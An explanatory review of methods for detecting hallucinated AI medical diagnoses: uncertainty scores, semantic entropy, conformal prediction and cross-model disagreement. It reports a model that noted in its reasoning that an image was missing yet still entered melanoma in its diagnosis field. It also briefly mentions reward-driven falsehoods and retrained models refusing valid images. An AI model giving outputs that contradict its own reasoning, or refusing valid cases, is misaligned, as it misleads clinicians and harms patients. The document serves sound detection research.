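# Detecting hallucinated outputs in AI medical diagnosis: ensemble disagreement, anomaly flags and uncertainty measures compared

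## What a hallucinated diagnosis is and how a detector is judged

A diagnostic AI system takes patient data, such as an X-ray, a photograph of a mole or hospital notes, and returns a finding or a diagnosis. A hallucination is an output that is false, or unsupported by either the patient's data or medical evidence, but stated as if it were supported. Hallucinated findings tend to read like sound ones, so researchers have looked for automatic signals that could flag them before a clinician or a patient acts on them. Three signals recur in the literature. An uncertainty measure scores how unsure one model is, using its probabilities, its stated confidence or its repeated answers. Ensemble disagreement is how much the outputs of separately built models differ for the same case. An anomaly detector tests statistically whether an input, or a model's internal state, is unlike a reference set.

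*Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) reports a simple case of a hallucinated finding. Vohra asked Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that takes images and text and writes text, to describe an image of a skin mole and give a final diagnosis. The prompt said that one image was attached and that the writer was a 65-year-old white man, but there was no image. In 94 of 100 runs, Claude named melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. When Vohra left out the sentence about the patient, Claude gave no diagnosis in any run. In 62 of the 94 melanoma runs, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that the image was missing but still entered melanoma in the diagnosis field. Hospital software that reads only that field would have received the melanoma diagnosis. The false claim of an attachment makes the prompt somewhat artificial, but Vohra points out that a retrieval failure can leave a real system in much the same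 position.

Hallucinated diagnoses have also reached patients' records. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, describes a healthy London man in his mid-twenties who was invited to diabetic eye screening. He had been to hospital with tonsillitis, but a summary from Annie, a document tool from the company Anima Health, recorded type 2 diabetes and likely angina, and gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City". A National Health Service (NHS) representative said a staff member had noticed the mistake but then saved the wrong version of the file.

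### Four sources of error

Wrong outputs have different causes, and the cause determines which signal might detect them. Experiments with missing or invalid images provide an example of each cause.

A confabulation is an arbitrary hallucination, meaning the model gives a different answer when asked again. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose five types of medical image, though the images did not exist. They asked each question 200 times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. The answers varied between normal findings, refusals and many diseases, including heart attacks that would need immediate treatment.

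A repeated error is a wrong answer that a model gives consistently. Claude's melanoma diagnosis is an example. A user who asked again would very probably have got the same diagnosis, and might have taken the repetition for confirmation.

A shared error is a wrong answer on which several different models agree. Given the same prompt about the mole, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also named melanoma more often than anything else, in 40 of 100 runs. When the supposed patient was a 32-year-old Black man with a chest X-ray, both models most often diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease (43 runs for Claude, 77 for GPT-5.4). Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no diagnosis in either case. Vohra notes that melanoma is more common in older white men and sarcoidosis in Black adults in the United States. The two models' mistakes may therefore coincide because both learned the same statistics or the same bias, but the experiment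 cannot separate these explanations.

The remaining source is an unfamiliar input, one unlike the data used to build or test the system, such as a blank picture or a scan of the wrong body part. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), ten base models answered from invalid image evidence 45% to 88% of the time. Retraining reduced that to 3% to 18%, but it also led to some refusals on valid images. Most of the remaining failures involved wrong images of the right kind, such as another person's chest X-ray in place of the patient's. An anomaly detector would have little to detect in such an image, since nothing about it is unusual.

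These categories overlap. The melanoma answer was a repeated error and to some extent a shared one, and it came from an input that no normal consultation would contain.

Writers differ over what to call these errors. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve "confabulation" for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning sensitive to irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. They exclude consistent errors learned from bad training data, falsehoods a model produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. They consider it unhelpful to group such different mechanisms under one name. By this definition, Gemini-3-Pro's scattered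 diagnoses are confabulations and Claude's melanoma diagnosis is not, although Vohra applies the word to both.

The melanoma case is a slightly awkward fit for the strict definition. Changing the seed left the answer stable, and paraphrasing the prompt barely changed it. But when Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion", Claude gave no diagnosis in any of the 100 runs. Whether that noun counts as an irrelevant detail is a matter of judgement.

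Some also object to the word "hallucination" because it likens a language model to a perceiving human. *Why we need to be careful with LLMs in medicine* discusses a proposal by Hicks, Humphries and Slater to say "bullshit" instead, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech indifferent to the truth. Asadi and colleagues want a separate word, "mirage", for answers about an image that nobody supplied, because the model then invents the whole situation rather than a detail within it. A diagnosis read from a missing image is still a hallucination under the definition given at the outset. Medical authors often widen the term. The definition quoted in *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* covers misleading as well as false information, and depends on possible harm to decisions and patients.

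The errors a system can make depend on the kind of output it produces. An image classifier has a fixed set of outputs, typically a probability for each finding on a list. It can report pneumonia in a healthy lung, but it cannot invent a symptom, a past operation or a disease that is not on its list. Language models, and vision-language models such as Claude and GPT-5.4, write free text and can make all of these errors. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* sorts their hallucinations into those that conflict with medical knowledge, those that depart from the user's query, and those that contradict the model's own earlier text. Uncertainty is also harder to measure in free text. A classifier outputs its probabilities directly, but two written answers may word the same diagnosis differently. Semantic entropy, one of the uncertainty measures, therefore groups answers by meaning before computing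 their spread.

### How often systems hallucinate

Published hallucination rates run from under 2% to over 80%, largely because researchers count different things. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim et al., 2025) defines a hallucination as any output that is factually wrong, illogical or without authoritative clinical support "in ways that could alter clinical decisions". It tested 11 models on seven tasks. The median share of responses free of hallucination was 76.6% for the seven general-purpose models and 51.3% for the four medical ones. Gemini-2.5 Pro reached 87.6%, and more than 97% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

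Several of those tasks involve recalling the title or web link of a journal article, so the medians are a poor guide to hallucination in diagnosis. In a test closer to clinical practice, the same group had seven medically qualified annotators check outputs on 20 published hospital cases. On the diagnosis task, the hallucination rate was 0% for OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 22% for GPT-4o. Physicians who audited outputs in the larger study attributed 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty causal or temporal reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge. If those faults are systematic, repeating the question will not expose them.

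Kim and colleagues also surveyed people who use such tools. In the 70 complete responses they analysed, 91.8% had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought them capable of harming patients. Of the 75 people who took part, 23 were physicians, 29 were medical researchers and 15 were data scientists or analysts, although the paper describes this as a survey of clinicians. When asked where they had encountered hallucinations, respondents mentioned literature reviews more than twice as often as patient diagnostics. The survey shows that users are familiar with the problem, but it does not measure what share of outputs are hallucinated.

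Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises an August 2026 preprint in which Bodanki, Capone and colleagues studied a hospital summarising tool from Epic, the maker of electronic record software, across a seven-hospital system. The system is probably Mount Sinai in New York, since one author, Girish Nadkarni, directs an institute there and Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* gives the group seven member hospitals. An automatic detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 small factual units and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinated. That figure is the share the detector flagged, although Yesil Science presents it as the share of facts that the tool fabricated. When the researchers generated summaries again, only 37.9% of 385 pairs had the same meaning. Some of that variation may be harmless, since two accurate summaries can select different facts.

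Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, found a much lower rate, with hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes. Most of the team worked at the company Tortus AI, and their pipeline summarised consultations, a task in which the model is given the source text.

Hallucination rates have been highest on images. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, models fabricated findings in 74.4% of 2,520 assessments. Gemini 2.0 had the lowest overall rate at 51.7% and Perplexity AI the highest at 82.8%. Supplying clinical context cut the rate from 81.4% to 67.4%. On difficult written cases with gastrointestinal symptoms, *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* reports 685 hallucinated responses out of 1,876. Rates ranged from 21.3%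 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. All of these models are older.

Rates for models released in 2026 are scarcer and vary widely between models. Vohra's experiment combined three types of image with 12 patient descriptions, for 36 combinations, but never attached an image. GPT-5.4 produced diagnoses in all 36 and Claude Opus 4.7 in six, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely did. Asadi and colleagues had earlier found that models of the previous generation, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described absent images more than 60% of the time on average. Neither experiment estimates how often an ordinary consultation goes wrong. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) cites a test on 100 clinical cases in which 8.9% of GPT-5.5's responses and 24.5% of Llama 4 Maverick's had the potential to cause severe harm.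 These are not hallucination rates, because advice can harm a patient by leaving something out, and many invented details are harmless.

Studies often do not measure hallucination. Only two of 11 studies of language models in the care of Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment quantified it, according to *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*. A scoping review, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, found 21 sources, five of them empirical, and did not pool their results because definitions and designs varied too much.

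### How to judge a detector

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are hallucinated and 950 are correct. A detector gives every output a warning score and flags those above a chosen threshold.

Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated outputs that the detector flags. At 80% sensitivity, it flags 40 of 50 hallucinated outputs and misses 10. Specificity is the share of correct outputs that it leaves alone. At 90% specificity, it passes 855 of 950 correct outputs and raises 95 false alarms. A clinician who checks all 135 flags finds 40 hallucinations, about 30% of the flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging would catch some of the 10 missed hallucinations but add false alarms.

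Now keep the detector as it is and change only how often the system hallucinates:

| Hallucinated outputs per 1,000 | True flags | False alarms | Misses | Share of flags that are right | Share of unflagged outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 8 | 99 | 2 | 7% | 0.2% |
| 50 (5%) | 40 | 95 | 10 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 120 (12%) | 96 | 88 | 24 | 52% | 2.9% |
| 750 (75%) | 600 | 25 | 150 | 96% | 40% |

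The 1% row is close to the sentence rate that Asgari and colleagues found, the 12% row to the flagged rate for the Epic tool, and the 75% row to the radiology result. At 1%, a clinician opens about 13 flags to find one real problem and may well stop looking. At 75%, nearly every flag is right, but two in five unflagged outputs are still wrong. The table generously assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. The mix of confabulations, repeated errors and unfamiliar inputs differs between hospitals and models, and a detector that catches one of these may miss another.

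AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen one of the 50 hallucinated outputs has a higher warning score than a randomly chosen one of the 950 correct outputs, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. If the detector in the example gave only two scores, flag or no flag, the hallucinated output would score higher in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of pairs and tie in another 26%, so the AUROC would be 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85. That figure is the same in every row of the table, so a hospital cannot work out from a high AUROC how many of its flags will be false.

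A detector's score also depends on which errors the evaluators count. Farquhar and colleagues designed their measure to detect confabulations, which are arbitrary errors, but scored it against all incorrect answers, including consistent ones. They regard the result as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations. For clinicians, the score against all errors is the relevant one, since a consistent error does as much damage as an arbitrary one.

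Calibration is the match between the confidence a system assigns to its answers and the share that are correct. Of 100 diagnoses given with 90% confidence, about 90 should be right. A well-calibrated system can still fail to distinguish hallucinated outputs from correct ones. If it assigned 95% confidence to each of the 1,000 outputs, it would be perfectly calibrated overall, because 950 are correct, but its AUROC would be 0.5. A system can also rank outputs perfectly and be poorly calibrated. If it assigned 99% confidence to each correct output and 98% to each hallucinated one, it would rank every correct output above every hallucinated one but have far too much confidence in the wrong answers.

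Coverage is the share of cases a system still answers after it withholds the uncertain ones. Withholding the 135 flagged outputs leaves 865, a coverage of 86.5%, and lowers the error rate from 5% to 1.2%. Someone else then has to handle the 135 withheld cases, including 95 that the system had diagnosed correctly.

Error rates also depend on whether they are counted per sentence or per note. If 1.47% of sentences are hallucinated and errors fall independently, a 20-sentence note contains at least one about 26% of the time. A sentence-level detector with 90% specificity would raise at least one false alarm on 88% of entirely correct 20-sentence notes, so a specificity that seems respectable for a single diagnosis can be too low for a long report.

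Studies often give only part of this information. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* tested OpenManus, which works through simulated consultations in several steps and was paired with a second model to block invented patient statements and measurements. The second model blocked 532 of 728 hallucinations, a sensitivity of 73%, and the 196 that got through affected the diagnosis in 69.6% of scenarios. Its specificity cannot be calculated from these counts. The published figure for the Epic study's detector is its agreement with physicians, which was 96.95% on 295 units from five summaries. If 12% of the units, about 35, were hallucinated, a detector that flagged nothing would agree with physicians on about 88%. The Epic detector's nine disagreements would then be compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from 74% to 100%.

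All these measures require someone to decide which outputs are hallucinated. In the study of gastrointestinal cases, the raters agreed closely, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.906. Kim and colleagues' annotators, who also had to name the type of hallucination, reached an overlap of only 0.272 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one AI-written timeline of a patient's illness, one annotator objected to the omission of an earlier gastric bypass, while two others objected to the timing of visits and findings. A detector's score would therefore have depended on which annotator's judgments it was tested against.

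## How one model's uncertainty is measured

Every detector needs a warning score, and the easiest source is the model that produced the answer. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next and picks one, usually with some randomness. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) sorts the available measures into four families, based on token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, the network's internal states, or the model's own assessment of its answer.

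### Scores from a single answer

Suppose a model must choose among four diagnoses labelled A to D. Its answer is a single token, and the probability of that token is the simplest confidence score. If the model gives A a probability of 0.6, its uncertainty is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

That score ignores how the model spreads the remaining 0.4 over the other options. The entropy of the answer distribution takes this into account:

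H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability of option k, and the sum runs over all the options. With base-10 logarithms, a model that assigns a probability of 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B has an entropy of 0.29. If B, C and D share the 0.4 equally, the entropy rises to 0.48. Entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely, which gives 0.60 for four options.

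A written diagnosis has many tokens. The probability of the whole text is the product of the token probabilities, so it shrinks as the text gets longer. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of only 0.12. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging over the N tokens, this time with natural logarithms:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Perplexity has a minimum of 1, and for those 20 tokens it is 1.11. But averaging can hide a low probability on the one word that matters. If 19 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the name of the disease has 0.1, the perplexity is 1.13, barely higher. Kang and colleagues describe variants that give more weight to the tokens that carry the answer. Farquhar and colleagues also average over length, but concede that the practice has "little theoretical justification".

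These scores require no extra model calls, but they do require token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't provide, according to Bouchard and Chauhan's *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025). *Knowing When to Abstain*, by Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), left OpenAI's reasoning models out of one comparison because their token probabilities were unavailable.

Stated confidence requires only the model's text output. The user asks the model how sure it is, on a scale from 0 to 100, either in the original prompt or in one further call. For a related measure, P(True), the user shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and records the probability of the token "True". This again requires access to token probabilities. Some versions also add calls by first sampling several alternative answers for the model to consider.

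Stated confidence works much better on some tasks than on others. Kang and colleagues tested it on GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. Its AUROC was 0.836 on trivia questions, slightly better than semantic entropy's 0.813, but 0.652 on mathematical word problems, worse than semantic entropy's 0.735. For the smaller LLaMA-3 8B, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.579 on the mathematical problems, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

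### Scores from repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and measure self-consistency, or how often the answers agree. The simplest score is the share of new answers identical to the original. This works with any model because it needs only the text of the answers, but the model must generate a full answer each time. It also penalises harmless differences in wording, since "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as a disagreement. Bouchard and Chauhan include a less strict version in which a small language model estimates how likely each new answer is to contradict the original.

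The sampling temperature, a setting that controls randomness, also matters. At low temperatures, a model almost always picks its most probable tokens, and Kang and colleagues warn that its answers then agree more often without being any more correct.

Semantic entropy deals with wording by comparing meanings. In the method that Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, the model first answers the question several times. A second model then goes through the answers and compares each with one member of every existing group, checking whether either answer implies the other. An answer joins a group only if the implication runs both ways, and otherwise starts a new one. "The patient has bacterial pneumonia" implies "the patient has pneumonia", but not the reverse, so these two would end up in different groups. The final step computes the entropy of the group shares:

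SE = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

The formula is the same as before, but pₖ is now the share of answers in group k. If token probabilities are available, pₖ can instead be the group's share of the total probability of the sampled answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well, so the method can be used on models that return only text.

The researchers tested semantic entropy on six open models, the largest of which was LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, and five sets of questions ranging from trivia to life sciences, with ten answers per question. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal states. These models are from 2023 and far weaker than current ones. The researchers also withheld the background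 passages that came with some questions, because the models made too few errors to study when they had them. Many hospital tools receive the source text, so the result applies less directly to them.

The grouping step can also introduce errors. In one example, some answers gave a launch date as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998. The method put these compatible answers in separate groups and raised a false alarm. In medicine, whether "pneumonia" and "bacterial pneumonia" should count as the same answer depends on whether the difference would change the treatment.

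Uncertainty takes more work to measure in long texts, because two reports on one patient may mention different things without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues split 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and then sampled three new answers to each question. With the same method, a radiology report with 20 claims and two questions per claim would need 120 extra answers, plus the model calls to compare them.

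### An example with 15 answers

Suppose a model answers a diagnostic question 15 times for each of three patients, and the hospital flags any semantic entropy above 0.3, calculated with base-10 logarithms.

| Sizes of the answer groups | Contributions to the entropy | Semantic entropy | Result at a cutoff of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 2 and 1 | 0.078 + 0.117 + 0.078 | 0.27 | Passes |
| 10, 3 and 2 | 0.117 + 0.140 + 0.117 | 0.37 | Flagged |
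| 15 identical wrong answers | 0 | 0 | Passes |

For the first patient, the largest group has a share of 12/15 = 0.8, which contributes −0.8 × log 0.8 = 0.078 to the semantic entropy. The second patient's answers vary enough to cross the cutoff, whether or not the majority diagnosis is correct. The third patient's diagnosis is wrong all 15 times, yet it gets the lowest possible warning score. Bouchard and Chauhan rescale semantic entropy to a confidence score between 0 and 1, which would be 0.77 for the first patient, 0.68 for the second and 1 for the third.

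The cutoff depends on the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, which many programs use, the first two entropies would be 0.63 and 0.86, and a cutoff of 0.3 would flag both patients.

Fifteen answers are also a small sample. If a model names a second diagnosis one time in ten, that diagnosis will not appear in any of the 15 answers in about 21% of cases. The melanoma diagnosis in Vohra's experiment, repeated in 94 of 100 runs, would probably have passed as well, because at that rate a set of 15 answers would score below 0.3 at least 94% of the time.

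### Why repeated errors pass

If a model produces the same spread of answers for two patients, any score computed from the spread alone will be the same for both, so no cutoff can separate them even if the most common answer is right for one and wrong for the other. Such scores are useful only to the extent that a model's wrong answers vary more than its right ones. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong. It attributes this to the fact that the probabilities compare an answer with the other answers the same model might give, not with the facts.

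In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared how well detectors catch errors that a model repeats and errors that vary. They took wrong answers from four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and sampled 15 further answers to each question. An error counted as repeated if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer. They then tested each detector on equal numbers of repeated and varying errors from two sets of trivia and science questions.

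| Measure | AUROC on varying errors | AUROC on repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy was almost certain to fail on these errors, because Tan and colleagues selected them for their lack of variation. An AUROC below 0.5 means that correct answers, which sometimes vary, tended to get higher warning scores than wrong ones. The other two rows, for token probability and P(True), are more informative because those scores were not used to select the errors. Token probability performed close to chance. P(True) remained somewhat useful, perhaps because judging a finished answer is a different task from writing one.

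Larger models may not solve this problem. Tan and colleagues also counted errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Varying errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If newer models follow the same pattern, repeated questioning will miss a growing share of their errors. Different models often made different repeated errors, which is one reason to compare models.

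Probes take less computation than sampling because, once trained, they need no extra answers. As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples which states accompany wrong answers. It requires the model's weights, which rules out most commercial models, and a set of checked answers to learn from. Some probes learn instead to predict semantic entropy from a single answer, and these presumably also tend to miss repeated errors. Probes trained on correctness did better on the repeated errors that Tan and colleagues collected, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86, though they scored higher on varying errors (0.86 to 0.96). When Tan and colleagues trained these probes on one set of questions and tested them on the other, the range for repeated errors fell to 0.69 to 0.79. Farquhar and colleagues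 saw a similar decline on unfamiliar questions, so a hospital could not assume that a probe trained on exam questions would work on its own notes.

### From a score to a guaranteed error rate

The cutoff of 0.3 in the example was arbitrary. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that chooses the cutoff from past cases with known answers, called calibration cases, and guarantees an average error rate.

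In its basic form, conformal prediction returns a set of diagnoses. Suppose a hospital has 99 calibration cases and wants the set to contain the true diagnosis for 90% of patients. For each case, it computes 1 minus the probability the model gave the true diagnosis, and takes the 90th smallest of these scores as the cutoff. If a new patient is like the earlier ones, the score of that patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being no higher than the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15, so a patient with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gets a set of two diagnoses. Machcha and colleagues use the size of this set as an uncertainty measure for medical exam questions.

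Free-text answers have no fixed list to choose from, so the method decides whether to answer at all. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, sample several answers, count how many agree with the most typical one, and withhold the answer if the count is below a cutoff λ. They choose the smallest λ for which

(n × L(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

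where n is the number of calibration cases, L(λ) is the share of them that the system would answer wrongly, and α is the highest acceptable error rate. With 199 cases and α = 5%, at most nine may be answered and wrong. On average over calibration samples and new cases, the share of new cases that the system answers wrongly will then be at most 5%. An individual hospital with an unlucky calibration sample could still exceed it.

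The guarantee does not improve the underlying score. Suppose the answers in 12 of the 199 calibration cases were unanimous but wrong. Any cutoff that accepted unanimous answers would accept all 12, so the system could meet the 5% target only by refusing every case.

The 5% is also a share of all cases, including those the system withholds. If it answers half of them, up to 10% of the answers clinicians see may be wrong, and if it answers a fifth, up to 25%. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore aim to guarantee accuracy among the answered cases. Their bound is the model's overall accuracy times the share of correct answers it keeps, divided by the share of questions it answers. A model that is right 60% of the time, keeps 90% of its correct answers and answers 70% of questions would be right in about 77% of its answers.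 The bound treats overall accuracy as known, although it is only estimated from the calibration cases. With their best score, an average of 75% of answers were correct across six datasets, which would be far too low for unsupervised diagnosis.

A hospital that wants to limit false alarms might use the method in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025). The method compares several uncertainty scores for a new question with the scores of questions that the model answered correctly. If only 4 of 99 such questions have a score at least as high as the new question's, the value for that score is (1 + 4)/(1 + 99) = 0.05. The method flags the answer when these values are low enough across the scores. With enough correctly answered questions for comparison, it keeps the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit with high probability,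 but it does not limit the number of missed hallucinations.

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to sentences in medical summaries. It sets a 15% limit on the chance that a summary contains an unflagged hallucinated sentence. Across five datasets, the actual rate was 5.7% to 12.8%, and the system flagged 8% to 24% of sentences. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the summaries but GPT-5-mini produced the warning score, so the score does not measure the writing model's own uncertainty. GPT-5 labelled which calibration sentences were hallucinated, so the guarantee covers hallucinations as GPT-5 labelled them. On 46 documents that clinicians checked, the system flagged 88% of the sentences they considered hallucinated.

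### Where the guarantee fails

Prediction sets can contain the true diagnosis at the target rate on average but much less often for some patients. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested prediction sets on images of seven skin conditions. The sets met the target rate overall, but they exceeded it for ordinary moles, the most common condition, and fell short of it for all six others, including melanoma.

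Mehrtens and colleagues also warn against trusting a set just because it contains only one diagnosis. With two possible diagnoses and a 90% target, a system could meet the target by returning both diagnoses for 90% of patients and only the wrong one for the other 10%. Every single-diagnosis set would then be wrong. Real classifiers usually do better on these sets, but because their underlying scores are good, not because of the guarantee.

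In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease, where the system predicts a range for each of a patient's future test results. They compared a single cutoff for all patients with a separate cutoff for each group. In 57 of 68 combinations of patient group, forecasting model and target, at least one of these methods fell short of the target for the high-risk group. With a single cutoff and a target of 90%, the ranges contained the actual results for 82.5% of visits by patients with severe symptoms in one cohort. Forecast errors were larger for these patients than for others, and more data would not have changed that.

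Separate cutoffs correct for larger errors but need enough patients in each group. With only four calibration patients in a group, the widest cutoff they can supply will hold for the next patient 80% of the time. A 95% target requires at least 19 calibration patients. For people with two copies of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, separate cutoffs met a 90% target only 56% of the time. Zhong and colleagues closed most of the gaps by pooling calibration data across repeated splits and keeping each group's range at least as wide as the general one. For the patients with severe symptoms, this reached 90% but made the ranges roughly twice as wide.

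*Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) notes that it is provably impossible to guarantee the target rate for every possible kind of patient without further assumptions about the data. Hospitals must therefore choose which groups the guarantee should cover, and the relevant groups are not always obvious. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) groups patients by whether staff recorded a particular measurement, such as urine output, because a model's errors can differ between patients with and without that measurement. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) tries to form useful groups without knowing attributes such as sex or race. It found that the alternative, adjusting the cutoff for each individual, often produced much larger sets and less stable results.

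The guarantee also assumes that new patients and calibration patients are exchangeable, meaning that the order in which they arrived carries no information. This assumption can fail when the scanner, the hospital or the prevalence of a disease changes. Mehrtens and colleagues trained tumour detectors on tissue images from three clinics, and the guarantee failed on images from two others. It also failed on images from the original clinics when the researchers changed the proportion that contained tumours. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored the guarantee.

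Two other studies show how large the shortfall can be. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, sets with a 90% target contained the true diagnosis 90.4% of the time on images from the original source and 84.2% on images from another dataset. The average set grew from 1.56 to 1.89 diagnoses, so measured uncertainty rose, but not enough to meet the target. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* transferred a pancreatic cancer model to a new group of patients and tried four conformal procedures with a 95% target. The best reached about 85%, and correcting for the change in patients did not help.

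One remedy is to keep adjusting the cutoff while the system is in use. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes a method that kept the error rate close to its target when the questions switched from general knowledge to medicine, although it withheld more answers. The method learns from feedback on the answers it gives. That feedback is immediate on a benchmark, but in a hospital the correct diagnosis may take weeks, and some patients never get one.

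## How disagreement between models is measured and when models fail together

Claude diagnosed melanoma from a missing image, and repeating the question would rarely have exposed the error. Comparing its answer with Gemini 3.1 Pro's would have, because Gemini gave no diagnosis. But GPT-5.4 often named melanoma too, so a hospital that compared one answer from Claude with one from GPT-5.4 would have found them agreeing on melanoma about 38% of the time. How well disagreement works as a warning depends on which models a system compares and how often they make the same mistake.

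### Three kinds of ensemble

Researchers use "ensemble" for three arrangements. The simplest is a set of repeated answers from one model, which tend to share the model's built-in errors. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs by 53 participants on a graduate computing course, who drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but about as accurate.

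Another kind of ensemble consists of copies of one model, each trained from different random starting weights. The copies end up slightly different and tend to disagree on cases that the training data leave open. But they all learn from the same data, so if most melanoma photographs in the training set include a ruler, every copy may learn to treat a ruler as a sign of melanoma. Training a large language model several times is also very expensive. A cheaper substitute is to add random noise to a trained model's weights. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* and found that the noisy copies sometimes improved error detection, but less than models from other developers did.

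The third kind combines models that different teams built with different designs or data. Only this kind can expose an error that comes from one model's data or design, because another model may not have learned the same error. In Hamidieh and colleagues' tests on trivia questions, taking 20 answers instead of 5 from Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, raised the AUROC only from 0.70 to 0.71. Comparing five answers, one each from Gemma and four models from other developers, gave an AUROC of 0.84.

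### Votes and pooled answers

The simplest measure of disagreement is the share of other models that disagree with the one being checked. If a model diagnoses pneumonia and one of four other models gives a different diagnosis, the disagreement is 25%. A monitor that checks a brain haemorrhage detector against five other models uses the same idea. For free text, the system must first group answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does.

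Taking one vote per model ignores each model's uncertainty. Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, instead draw an equal number of answers from each model, then pool and group them. Their consortium voting method takes the final answer from the largest group. Their warning score, consortium entropy, is the entropy of the group shares, calculated by applying the semantic entropy formula to answers from several models.

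Suppose a hospital asks three models five times each, and each model always repeats its own diagnosis. With base-10 logarithms and the cutoff of 0.3 from the earlier example, the results are:

| Diagnoses | Shares of the 15 answers | Consortium entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three models share one error | 1 | 0 | Wrong diagnosis passes |
| Two models are right and one is wrong | 2/3 and 1/3 | 0.28 | Right diagnosis passes |
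| Two models share an error and one is right | 2/3 and 1/3 | 0.28 | Wrong diagnosis passes |
| Each model gives a different diagnosis | 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3 | 0.48 | Flagged |

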